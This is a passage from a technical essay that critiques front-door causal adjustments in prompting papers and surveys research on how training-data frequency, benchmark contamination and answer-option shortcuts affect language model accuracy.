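Li and colleagues write the standard formula without the weights P(q), as a sum of P(c | Q) P(A | c, q) over all c and q. In the worked example, that sum for questions with the phrase is 0.75 × (0.82 + 0.58) + 0.25 × (0.42 + 0.18) = 1.2, which can't be a probability because it exceeds 1. Holding q fixed instead reduces the expression to P(A | Q).

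### The conditional version

For tasks with documents, Zhao and colleagues draw a graph in which the external knowledge, E, is a common cause of Q and C, so the standard criterion fails if the analyst ignores E. The conditional front-door criterion allows such a common cause as long as the analyst measures it. C must still carry the whole effect of Q on A. E must block every back-door path from Q to C, and Q and E together must block every back-door path from C to A.

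Among cases with the same documents, the graph is the ordinary front-door graph again. The standard formula therefore applies within each value of E, and since the query does not affect the documents, the analyst can average the results using P(e):

P(A | do(q)) = Σ_e P(e) Σ_c P(c | q, e) Σ_q′ P(A | c, q′, e) P(q′ | e).

Zhao and colleagues reach this result with the do-calculus. Because they treat the query as a constant, they then omit both P(q′ | e) and the sum over q′. That leaves

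Σ_e P(e) Σ_c P(c | q, e) P(A | c, q, e) = Σ_e P(A | q, e) P(e).

Summing over every possible chain of thought gives the probability of the answer, so the chain drops out of the formula. This leaves a back-door adjustment for E, which can remove confounding caused by the documents but not confounding caused by U, the reason for using a front-door method. Li and colleagues take the same step in their 2026 method.

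An extension of the worked example shows how much this matters. Let E be 1 for half the questions, independently of U, and let it make both the phrase and the reasoning step more likely:

P(Q=1 | U, E) = 0.1 + 0.6U + 0.2E

P(C=1 | Q, E) = 0.05 + 0.5Q + 0.4E.

The answer depends on C and U as before, and U no longer affects the reasoning directly. Inserting the phrase still raises the rate of stock answers from 0.4 to 0.6. The four ways of estimating that gap of 0.2 give very different results:

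| Method | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Observed rates, no adjustment | 0.47 |
| Standard front-door formula, ignoring E | 0.22 |
| Conditional front-door formula | 0.20 |
| Conditional formula without the sum over queries | 0.45 |

Ignoring E causes only a small error here, but omitting the sum over queries restores nearly all of the spurious gap. The shortened conditional formula therefore does much worse than the standard formula it was meant to improve on.

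### Altered documents as a substitute for intervention

Zhao and colleagues argue that causal inference normally assumes that one can intervene on the cause, and that a fixed query makes this impossible. They therefore alter the documents, which changes the model's reasoning, and describe this as "effectively mimicking how Q would behave under different contexts".

However, the front-door formula doesn't require anyone to intervene on the cause. Pearl presents it as a way to learn the effect of smoking from nonexperimental data, though the data must include both smokers and non-smokers. The problem with a fixed query is therefore that Q doesn't vary, and altering the documents varies only E.

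Pearl also considers when an experiment on one variable can stand in for an experiment on another. To learn how cholesterol affects heart disease, for instance, researchers might control people's diets. He shows that this works if diet affects the heart only through cholesterol and researchers can recover the effect of cholesterol once they control diet. The documents do not meet the first requirement. In Zhao and colleagues' graph, E has its own arrow to the chain of thought, so it can change the answer without going through the query. When the query is held fixed, none of E's influence goes through it.

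The extended example allows a direct test, in which we take only the questions that contain the phrase and assign documents to them at random after the questions have been written. The new documents do not change where the questions came from, so 80% of the questions still belong to the copied family. Averaged over the documents, the model gives the stock answer at a rate of 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.72. This matches the uncorrected rate in the original example, where the rate under intervention is 0.6.

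Li and colleagues keep the documents E fixed and combine them with the query, so the sum over e has only one term and the formula reduces to P(A | q, e). This is the probability of the answer given the whole prompt, which a vote over sampled chains already estimates.

For *Hairspray*, that vote favoured "Jaret" by three to two. Averaging over altered documents could reverse the order, but not because it removed the influence of U. For example, if an altered cast list replaced Kerry Butler with another actress, "Marie" might no longer be the right answer.

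## Studies of training data: how word counts shape answers

The prompting methods use the front-door formula because nobody has measured the hidden factor U. But some developers publish their models' training text, so researchers can count how often words and names occur together in it, which is one candidate for U. They can then ask how a model's answers would differ if those counts had been different. This intervention changes the training text and would produce a different network, whereas do(Q) changes only the prompt.

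### Frequency and accuracy

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often each number appears in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English text. They gave GPT-J-6B, a model trained on the Pile, questions such as "What is 23 times 18?" and compared its accuracy when the first number was among the most common 10% and the least common 10%. With two demonstrations in the prompt, the gap was 77.6 percentage points for multiplication and 16.8 for addition. When they ranked the multiplication questions by how often the first number appears within five words of the correct answer, the gap grew to 89.9 points. Converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, showed no gap once the prompt contained eight demonstrations.

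Razeghi and colleagues state that they make no causal claim and that they may have missed confounders. Difficulty is an obvious one, because small and round numbers are both common in text and easy to multiply. A network with a general but unreliable method of multiplication would do better on 10 × 18 than on 87 × 18 even if 10 and 87 appeared equally often in its training data.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found a similar pattern for facts. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both the main entity in the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM-176B's accuracy on the TriviaQA benchmark rose from 25% to above 55% as this count rose from 10 to 10,000. The count only roughly measures how often the corpus states the fact.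 In a check of 300 documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

The likely confounder here is prominence. Famous people and places appear in more documents, and facts about them may also be easier to guess or appear in plainer sentences. To test whether questions about rare facts are inherently harder, Kandpal and colleagues looked at human accuracy on another benchmark, Natural Questions, and found that people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But those people had the necessary text in front of them, so their scores measure how hard it is to find an answer in a passage, which may have little to do with how hard it is to learn or guess one.

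Prominence also affects which questions people write. Most TriviaQA questions are about facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents. Across a test set, a subject's prominence can therefore influence both the question and the answer, as the hidden cause U is supposed to. However, any association triggered by the name in a prompt is still part of the query's effect.

### Back-door adjustment with corpus counts

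Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to estimate causal effects, not just correlations like those of Razeghi and colleagues, without retraining any models. Their example is the prompt "Barack Obama was born in [blank]", with Chicago as the place mentioned most often with Obama in the training text. A model that ignored the word "born" would then answer "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". They also imagine a corpus in which Washington is mentioned with him most often. If a model trained on that corpus would answer "Washington", the counts are a cause of the answer.

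They test three hypotheses about what influences a model's answer:

- **Exact match:** the model has seen this very sentence, and repeats the word that completed it.
- **Pattern-object co-occurrence:** the model gives the answer that most often appears with the phrasing, such as "was born in", whoever the subject is.
- **Subject-object co-occurrence:** the model gives the answer that most often appears with the subject, whatever the prompt asks about it.

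The causal graph of Elazar and colleagues starts with facts about the world, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. The facts determine how often a subject and an object appear in the same sentence. The facts, these counts and the available phrasings produce the sentences of the corpus, and the corpus shapes the model. The facts and phrasings also determine the test prompt, so they are common causes of the corpus and the prompt. Because every variable in the graph is measurable, the researchers can use back-door adjustment.

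For the third hypothesis, let H = 1 if an object is the one that occurs most often with the subject, and let M = 1 if the model's answer is that object. The confounder c is the number of sentences the subject and object share, grouped into five ranges. The adjusted probability is

P(M=1 | do(H)) = Σ_c P(M=1 | H, c) P(c),

and the effect is the difference between H = 1 and H = 0.

Elazar and colleagues compare the object that appears most often with each subject to the runner-up. For example, the browser Safari shares 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google. Given "Safari is a product of [blank]", the model answers "Apple", the most frequent object. Given "Safari was sold to [blank]", it answers "Boeing", which matches neither. Elazar and colleagues wrote 194 prompts of this second kind, where the usual answer is probably wrong, to detect models that respond to the subject and ignore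 the rest of the sentence. The two objects in a matched pair share a prompt, so both are compared with the same prediction. The effect is therefore how much more often, in percentage points, the model's answers match the most frequent object than the runner-up, after adjusting for the counts.

They applied the method to 32 fill-in-the-blank models, all small by current standards: two sizes of BERT, 25 copies of BERT trained from different random starting points (the MultiBERTs), four sizes of ALBERT, and a version of RoBERTa they trained themselves. All 32 were trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books.

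| Hypothesis | Adjusted for | BERT-base | BERT-large | MultiBERTs, mean | ALBERT, range | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Phrasing, truth of the fact, shared sentences | 2.95 | 4.14 | 3.73 | 4.24 to 6.32 | 5.39 |
| Pattern-object | Whether the sentence is in the corpus | 12.42 | 9.27 | 9.12 | 3.10 to 8.15 | 16.62 |
| Subject-object | Shared sentences | 18.54 | 19.81 | 17.83 | 13.95 to 16.52 | 5.83 |

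Untrained networks, which cannot have learned any counts, gave effects close to zero for exact match and subject-object co-occurrence. For pattern-object co-occurrence, the effects ranged from −3.52 to 3.58, so the lowest ALBERT figure could be noise. RoBERTa was trained on the same text as the others but relied more on the phrasing and less on the subject, so the counts alone do not determine which shortcut a model learns. Elazar and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa differed because BERT and ALBERT were also trained to judge pairs of sentences.

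The averages don't show how much the effect varies between relations. For the MultiBERTs, the subject-object effect was 57.6 points for capitals but only 1.9 for places of birth, the relation in the Obama example. That example illustrates the hypothesis well but is not typical of the measured effects.

Elazar and colleagues also saved RoBERTa after each of its 83 passes through the data. The two co-occurrence effects levelled off after about 20 passes. The exact-match effect stayed near zero for about 30 passes and then rose slowly to 5.39, while accuracy on factual questions stayed around 22% for most of the training. Repetition apparently made the model memorise sentences without teaching it more facts.

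The accuracy of these estimates depends on the accuracy of the causal graph. Elazar and colleagues call unobserved confounding the "Achilles heel" of studies like theirs, and they leave it to later work to test how strong a missing confounder would have to be to overturn the results. The confounder they do measure is grouped into coarse ranges. Paris shares 31,535 sentences with France and 3,042 with Germany, but both counts fall in the top range, so the adjustment treats them as equal.

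A positive effect may also have a cause other than co-occurrence. A model that completes "Paris is not the capital of [blank]" with "France" is counted as relying on co-occurrence, but it might have learned that Paris is the capital of France and failed to account for the word "not". A simulated model that always answered correctly showed a subject-object effect of only 0.23, which rules out accurate knowledge alone as the explanation, but not accurate knowledge combined with a failure to account for "not". This combination could explain part of the large effect for capitals.

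### Retraining on altered text

Retraining a model on altered text avoids the need for a complete causal graph, because the experimenter decides what changes. Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a large web corpus. They then deleted every document relevant to a sample of TriviaQA questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on questions that had few, which both models answered poorly. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, and the comparison covers only questions whose documents were deleted, so some of the drop may reflect a generally weaker model.

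Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, ran a more tightly controlled version on OLMo 2, a model family whose training text and checkpoints (copies saved during training) are public. They chose facts that the model first answered correctly at a particular checkpoint. They then went back to an earlier checkpoint and repeated that stretch of training, replacing the documents that mentioned both the fact's subject and its object. They kept the other documents, and their order, the same.

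Replacing between 0.5% and 4.7% of the documents lowered accuracy on the chosen facts but barely affected accuracy on others. Moving relevant documents earlier in training made the model learn the facts sooner. Substitute documents that expressed the same kind of relation between other names helped no more than unrelated documents, so the specific pair of names mattered.

Co-occurrence in that stretch of text was only part of the cause. Without it, accuracy was still 31 to 67 points above what a model would score by always giving the most common answer for each relation. Replacing every document that mentioned either name eliminated the learning, but this changed 17% to 44% of the documents and presumably removed much else that the model could have learned about those subjects. Nadkarni and colleagues point out that earlier training text, which they did not change, could account for some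 of the remaining accuracy.

Nadkarni and colleagues also tested school science questions from the SciQ benchmark, using a keyword search to find the relevant documents. The smaller OLMo 2 model had initially answered all the selected questions correctly. It scored 89.8% when they repeated the training on the original text and 48.3% when they repeated it on the altered text. They attribute the drop from 100% to 89.8%, which occurred with unchanged data, to randomness in how the hardware divides up the work. Anyone comparing the altered model with the original checkpoint would have mistaken those roughly ten points for an effect of the documents.

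A third experiment concerns gender bias, which McMilin could study only through models' outputs. Nadkarni and colleagues switched the pronouns in documents that mention stereotypically male or female occupations, changing less than 1% of the training tokens. Both sizes of OLMo 2 then showed less bias in identifying which person a pronoun referred to.

Other experiments train a finished model further. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), models learned new facts about entities that had been frequent in their original training but soon forgot those facts, and they learned little or nothing about rare entities. The experimenters did not assign the original frequencies, so the entities' prominence could again be a confounder.

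Retraining can show that something in the data causes a model's answers, but not how the network produces them. A model that only associates "Paris" with "France" and one that has learned what a capital is would both become less accurate if the relevant documents were removed from the training data. A wrong answer could also mean either that the model never stored the fact or that it stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. Distinguishing these cases takes further tests, some of them on the network's internal activity.

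### Tracing answers and reasoning to documents

Researchers can also start from an answer and look for training text that may have influenced it. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that searches an OLMo model's entire training data for passages identical to parts of its response. A match shows that the passage was in the training data, but the model might have written the same words without it.

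In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used influence functions to estimate how much less probable a response would be if a given document had been missing from training. They ranked 5 million documents by their influence on two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, such as two-step arithmetic or finding the slope of a line. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger, but almost never for the mathematical questions. Documents that influenced one mathematical question tended to influence others of the same type, and they often demonstrated the method in words or code.

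This suggests that the models had learned procedures and were not just repeating stored solutions. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) also supports this interpretation. Model outputs followed the frequency of phrases in the corpus on TriviaQA but showed no significant relation to it on the word problems of GSM8K. However, Ruis and colleagues chose mathematical tasks on which the models were at least 80% accurate, and memorised answers may play a larger role in the problems that models get wrong.

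They measured the influence of training documents on the whole response and found that the documents affect the chain of thought as well as the final answer. If U stands for something in the training text, the front-door graph therefore needs an arrow from U to C, which the front-door formula does not allow.

### Frequency in newer models

Frequency in the training text still affects the answers of open models in 2025 and 2026, especially early in training. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that OLMo is more likely to recall a fact the more often it appears in the training text, and that this relation emerges early and strengthens over time. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that a small OLMo 2 model at first relies on frequency in most of nine comparison tasks, such as deciding which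 of two countries is larger.

A strong trend across groups of questions can predict little about any one of them. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) examines how much OLMo-7B's preference for the correct answer changed between two points in training. Of the counts, the rarity of the answer best predicted this change, but it explained only about 2% of the variation. Those counts came from a sample of about 26 billion tokens and covered only short phrases, so better data might explain more.

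For models that reason at length, the evidence is less direct because their developers rarely publish the training text. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested OpenAI's o1, an early model of this type, on common and rare versions of the same tasks. The model was much less sensitive to the difference than earlier models were. The gap between common and rare versions reappeared when the tasks were harder, and also showed up in how much text o1 generated before answering.

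Longer reasoning also helps models recall facts that need no deduction. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with repetitions of "Let me think." The model's accuracy on a set of difficult factual questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. Real reasoning helped more, apparently because it brought up related facts that made the answer easier to retrieve.

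*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and whether they could recall them, using page views to estimate how common each fact is. To check storage, the researchers gave a model the original passage up to the missing name. To check recall, they asked about the fact without the passage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least viewed. This suggests that a model of this size does worse on rare facts mostly because it has trouble recalling them.

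When Gemini 3 Pro reasoned before answering, recall rose by 11.3 points for popular facts and 20.1 points for rare ones, which narrowed the gap from about 21 points to 12.5. Part of the narrowing is a ceiling effect, since recall of popular facts had reached about 96% and had little room to rise. Reasoning prevented many errors of both kinds, but those that remained were more concentrated among the rare facts. The model failed on rare facts about 2.4 times as often as on popular ones without reasoning (36.7% against 15.4%), and about four times as often with reasoning (16.6% against 4.1%).

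## Tests that remove or alter the question

Most developers do not publish their training text, so outsiders usually cannot count the words in it or retrain a model without certain documents, but they can change the questions. Some researchers remove information that should be needed to answer a question and check whether the model still answers correctly. Others alter the question and check whether accuracy falls.

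### Removing the premise

Removing an essential part of a question serves as a negative control, a test for hidden bias that looks for an effect where there should be none. Suppose people vaccinated against flu die less often than unvaccinated people even in summer, when there is almost no flu. The vaccine cannot explain this, so the two groups must differ in some other way. Similarly, if a language model still beats guessing when an essential part of the question is missing, it must be getting the answer from somewhere else, such as the remaining text or its memory of the test.

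In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) studied a task in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, the largest of their ten datasets, it labelled 69.0% of the test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. It did better than always choosing the most common label on six of the ten datasets.

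The wording of SNLI's hypotheses gives clues to their labels because crowd workers wrote them with the labels in mind. Each worker saw a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) gives the example of a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks. The contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." The neutral hypothesis, which the caption neither implies nor rules out, adds the purpose of helping to provide for her family. If many workers use the same patterns, a classifier can guess the label from words like "not".

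This fits the test-set version of confounding described earlier. The label came first, and it both influenced the wording of the hypothesis and determined the correct answer. Unlike the hidden factor in the prompting papers, the label is recorded in the dataset for every item. Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on data that language models wrote. Classifiers trained on such data did much better on other models' data than on SNLI, which suggests that the models write in similar ways.

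### Answering from the options alone

These classifiers could learn a dataset's quirks from thousands of labelled examples. General-purpose models given only a few examples can often pick the right option without seeing the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested four open models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models beat the baseline of always choosing the most common answer, by as much as 33 points. The highest score, 58.5%, came from LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag. Humans wrote the right answers in that benchmark and a model wrote the wrong ones, so LLaMA-2 may have picked out the right answers by their style.

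To test for memorised answers, Balepur and colleagues kept the question but made all four options identical or blank, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could answer. Scores exceeded the baseline only once, and only slightly. This is good evidence against memory of the letter but not against memory of the answer's text. They also removed the question and had models guess it, then answer their own guess. On ARC, a set of school science questions, LLaMA guessed an answerable question and used it to reach the right option 43 times, and 42% of those guesses meant the same as the original question.

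*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) repeated the test with 12 newer models and 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC without seeing the questions. Reasoning before answering significantly improved options-only accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 25 when the models also saw the question. In a sample of 180 chains of thought from ARC, models recalled facts, ruled out false statements and inferred the question. The inferred question matched the real one in 83% of successful attempts and 9% of failures.

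They argue that such success is not always a flaw, because students with partial knowledge make informed guesses in the same way. But it clearly is in some cases. One hidden question was about exothermic reactions, and its options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the engine, but its reason was that the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model got the item wrong. The chains of thought are only suggestive evidence, since a model's written reasoning may not be what determined its answer.

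A model that works out the question from the options has used relevant knowledge, and its score is evidence of that knowledge. It is not evidence that the model can read a question and act on it. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, estimate how much the options contribute when the model does see the question. If A_FT is its accuracy without options, A_MC its accuracy with them and k the number of options, their measure is equivalent to

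E = A_MC − [A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k].

The bracketed term is the score the model would get by solving what it can without the options and guessing at random on the rest. With four options and an accuracy of 60% without them, that is 70%, so a score of 82% would be an excess of 12 points. Across 27 models and 15 benchmarks, large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to score significantly higher than they did without options. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), however, removing the options from a test about people's beliefs improved the scores of reasoning models, while the score of Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%.

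A more recent options-only test uses 11,990 questions from Ukraine's examination for appeal court judges. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer each question eight times, seeing only the options in random order, and removed the questions it got right five or more times. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5%.

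Some of a blind score can come from a preference for certain answer positions. If a model picks position j with frequency q_j, and the right answer is there with frequency g_j, the preference alone gives an expected score of Σ_j q_j g_j. Llama 3.1 8B chose A on 92% of the items, and A was right on 29% of them, so almost all of its score came from this preference.

| Model | Score from options alone | Expected from position habit | Excess, in points (95% interval) |
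|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | 26.5 (25.4 to 27.6) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | 24.0 (22.9 to 25.1) |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | 10.5 (9.5 to 11.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | 8.1 (7.2 to 9.1) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | 24.3% | 3.1 (2.3 to 3.9) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | 0.5 (0.0 to 0.9) |

The questions have been public since July 2024, so the models may have seen them in training. To test this, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked the models to reproduce it, since nobody could derive an examiner's invented wording from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of 406 cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, which makes some exposure plausible. But Gemini did no better on those items when answering blind (a difference of −3.3 points, 95% interval −20 to +14), although the interval is wide enough that a moderate effect is still possible.

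Knowledge of the law is a more likely explanation. One item asks what a person under 14 may do independently, and the right answer is "minor everyday transactions". A wrong option reads "various everyday transactions", a phrase the law doesn't use. Someone who knows the civil code could pick the right answer without seeing the question, so removing the question doesn't work as a negative control. On another legal benchmark, LEXam, where most options have the form "i and iii", the same test gave scores at chance.

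### Completing truncated questions

A model that has memorised a test question should be able to finish it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the wording exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. In one example, the base version of Qwen2.5 received only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", completed the original question, about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and solved it correctly.

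Newer problems test whether Qwen is just good at guessing how mathematics problems end. On a version of LiveMathBench from May 2025, the same Qwen model completed none of the 100 problems and answered 2% correctly. It completed 6 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, but none of the 30 from 2025. These results are strong evidence of contamination, and much more direct than a drop in accuracy on altered questions.

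The finding bears on an earlier puzzle about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reinforcing the attempts that earn a reward. Rewarding Qwen2.5's answers at random had improved its scores on MATH-500, but this did little for Llama. Wu and colleagues considered whether Qwen was retrieving memorised answers or was so strong at mathematics that even poor training helped. They repeated the training on randomly generated arithmetic, which the model could not have seen. Accurate rewards produced steady improvement, but random rewards did not.

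They conclude that contamination explains the puzzle. However, the new problems, unlike the old ones, are long calculations whose answers often run to many decimal places, and the researchers had to give partial credit for close answers to make the training work. Much of the original gain also came from learning the expected format. The arithmetic experiment therefore supports the contamination account but does not separate contamination from these other factors.

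### Changing the rules or the numbers

Alteration tests can keep a problem's wording but change its correct answer. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, did this for 11 tasks. One task included addition in base 9, where each column carries at nine, so 27 + 15 is 43 instead of 42. They also rewrote the premises of logic problems to contradict common sense, and had models run programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero. GPT-4 and three other models of the time usually did better than chance on the altered tasks but consistently worse than on the standard ones.

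A model might fail because it did not understand the new rule, so Wu and colleagues checked this with simpler questions, such as which number comes next in base 9. They also state that their interpretation depends on the two versions being about equally hard. Base-9 addition takes the same number of steps as ordinary addition, but people and models have had far less practice with it. A drop in performance could therefore occur even if the model has memorised no sums and uses a general method that it carries out less reliably in an unfamiliar base.

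Other tests change a question's surface details but keep its logic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 word problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, which gave them 50 test sets of 100 questions. They kept the numbers in similar ranges so that the arithmetic would not become much harder. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new sets than on the original questions, though the drop for GPT-4o was negligible. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

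Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasise how much each model's accuracy varied between sets. The gap between the best and worst sets was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Chance could explain gaps of this size. If a model is right about 80% of the time, random variation alone gives its score on a set of 100 questions a standard deviation of up to 4 points, and its best and worst scores across 50 such sets could typically differ by as much as 18 points.

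The drop from the original questions is harder to dismiss, since 21 of the 25 models scored towards the upper end of their range on the originals. However, these 21 results are not independent, because every model answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than the typical variant, nearly all the models would do better on them, and contamination would produce the same pattern.

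### Replacing the right option

In multiple-choice tests, researchers can replace the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct. A model can no longer succeed by recognising a familiar answer. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, applied this change to 13,346 questions from MMLU, a public benchmark covering 57 subjects, and to 950 unpublished university entrance questions. On average, models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the unpublished questions. The table gives results in English for some of the models.

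| Model | MMLU: original → altered | Drop in points | Private: original → altered | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% → 60% | 12 | 60% → 54% | 6 |
| o3-mini | 89% → 65% | 24 | 92% → 77% | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 84% → 58% | 26 | 85% → 69% | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% → 40% | 46 | 87% → 53% | 34 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% → 9% | 57 | 72% → 14% | 58 |

GPT-3.5's 9% is well below what it would get by guessing, so the model was avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learn to do this from real exams, where "none of the others" is usually wrong. Avoiding the option can lower a model's score even if it has not memorized the question.

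A smaller medical study shows how difficulty could produce the same gap as memorisation. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made the same substitution in 100 questions from the MedQA benchmark. A clinician checked whether the new option was in fact correct, and only 68 questions made it into the test set. Llama-3.3-70B answered 55 of the 68 originals correctly and 29 of the altered versions:

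55/68 − 29/68 = 80.9% − 42.6% = 38.2 points.

Two quite different accounts give these figures. For simplicity, both assume that the model never gets the altered version right after failing the original.

| Questions | If the model relies on memory | If the altered versions are harder |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | It can solve either version | It can rule out every wrong option |
| 26 | It recognises the familiar answer | A wrong option seems plausible, but the right one seems more so |
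| 13 | It fails both versions | A wrong option seems the most plausible |

In the right-hand column the model has memorised nothing. It answers 55 of the original questions correctly by picking the best option available. When the correct option is removed, it has to rule out all the others, which it does for only 29 questions.

Bedi and colleagues give a 95% interval of 27.0 to 51.4 points for this drop. The drop was 8.8 points (interval 2.7 to 18.9) for DeepSeek-R1 and 16.2 points (interval 10.8 to 29.7) for o3-mini. All the endpoints they report are multiples of 1/74, so the intervals may come from a set of 74 questions instead of 68. The intervals describe uncertainty about the size of the drop and can't be used to determine which column of the table is correct.

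Private questions help to separate the two explanations. Memory should play little part in GPT-4o's answers to them, but its accuracy still fell by 16 points. If the substitution makes both sets harder by the same amount, exposure can explain at most 10 points of GPT-4o's 26-point drop on MMLU, and none of GPT-3.5's drop. Even the 10-point figure is uncertain, because the two sets cover different subjects and their wrong options may not be equally tempting.

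Later studies confirm that the wrong options matter. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), models chose "none of the above" in 93% to 100% of lists made of random wrong options, but in only 7% to 37% of lists drawn from European Court of Human Rights cases. In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026), which tests models on medical images, adding "none of the above" while keeping the right answer lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 6.8 points, while replacing the right answer with it lowered accuracy by 12.3 to 32.7 points. Most of the drop in that test therefore came from losing the right answer, as both accounts would predict.

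A good score on the altered questions can also mislead, because a model might choose "none of the above" by default when it can't solve a question. *DialToM* (2026) tested this by offering that option when another answer was right, and found that models rarely chose it. In *RealFin* (2026), however, several models correctly chose it on more than 85% of finance questions but gave a sound explanation on only 8% to 30%.

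Changing the task can produce drops of this size even if memory plays little part. Li, Huang and colleagues (*METER*, 2026) wrote three kinds of questions about each of 4,145 passages, after discarding any causes and effects that GPT-5 or two other models could connect without the passage. GPT-5 was right about causes 93% of the time, about the results of new actions 82% of the time, and about what would have happened otherwise 72% of the time. All three kinds of questions used the same passages, so the 21-point difference presumably reflects how hard the questions were.

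### Replacing names with placeholders

In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) test whether models follow the causal structure of a problem or rely on familiar words such as "smoking" and "cancer". Many of their questions come from CLadder, a benchmark that states some probabilities and asks for a causal conclusion. In these questions, they replaced the variable names with X1, X2 and so on, and left the numbers unchanged. On CRASS and e-CARE, two benchmarks of everyday causal reasoning, they replaced every noun. The table shows average accuracy for five small models and nine large ones, leaving out Qwen2.5-7B on CRASS and e-CARE because it gave the same answer to every question. The CLadder figures cover questions about interventions.

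| Benchmark and number of questions | Small models | Drop in points | Large models | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, 500 | 61.8% → 54.2% | 7.6 | 64.2% → 57.5% | 6.7 |
| CRASS, 274 | 74.8% → 47.8% | 27.0 | 91.6% → 62.0% | 29.6 |
| e-CARE, 1,000 | 68.3% → 57.2% | 11.1 | 81.1% → 63.0% | 18.1 |

The 95% interval for the 7.6-point drop is 6.4 to 8.8, but it reflects variation among five models, not among questions. The large models included Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2, so the effect is not limited to small or old systems.

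Yu and Zhou argue that because the causal task has not changed, a drop in performance must come from the loss of familiar words. This is doubtful for CRASS and e-CARE. If a question asks what would have happened had a man drunk poison instead of water, a solver needs to know which of the two was poison. Replacing every noun removes that information, so even a perfect reasoner would do worse.

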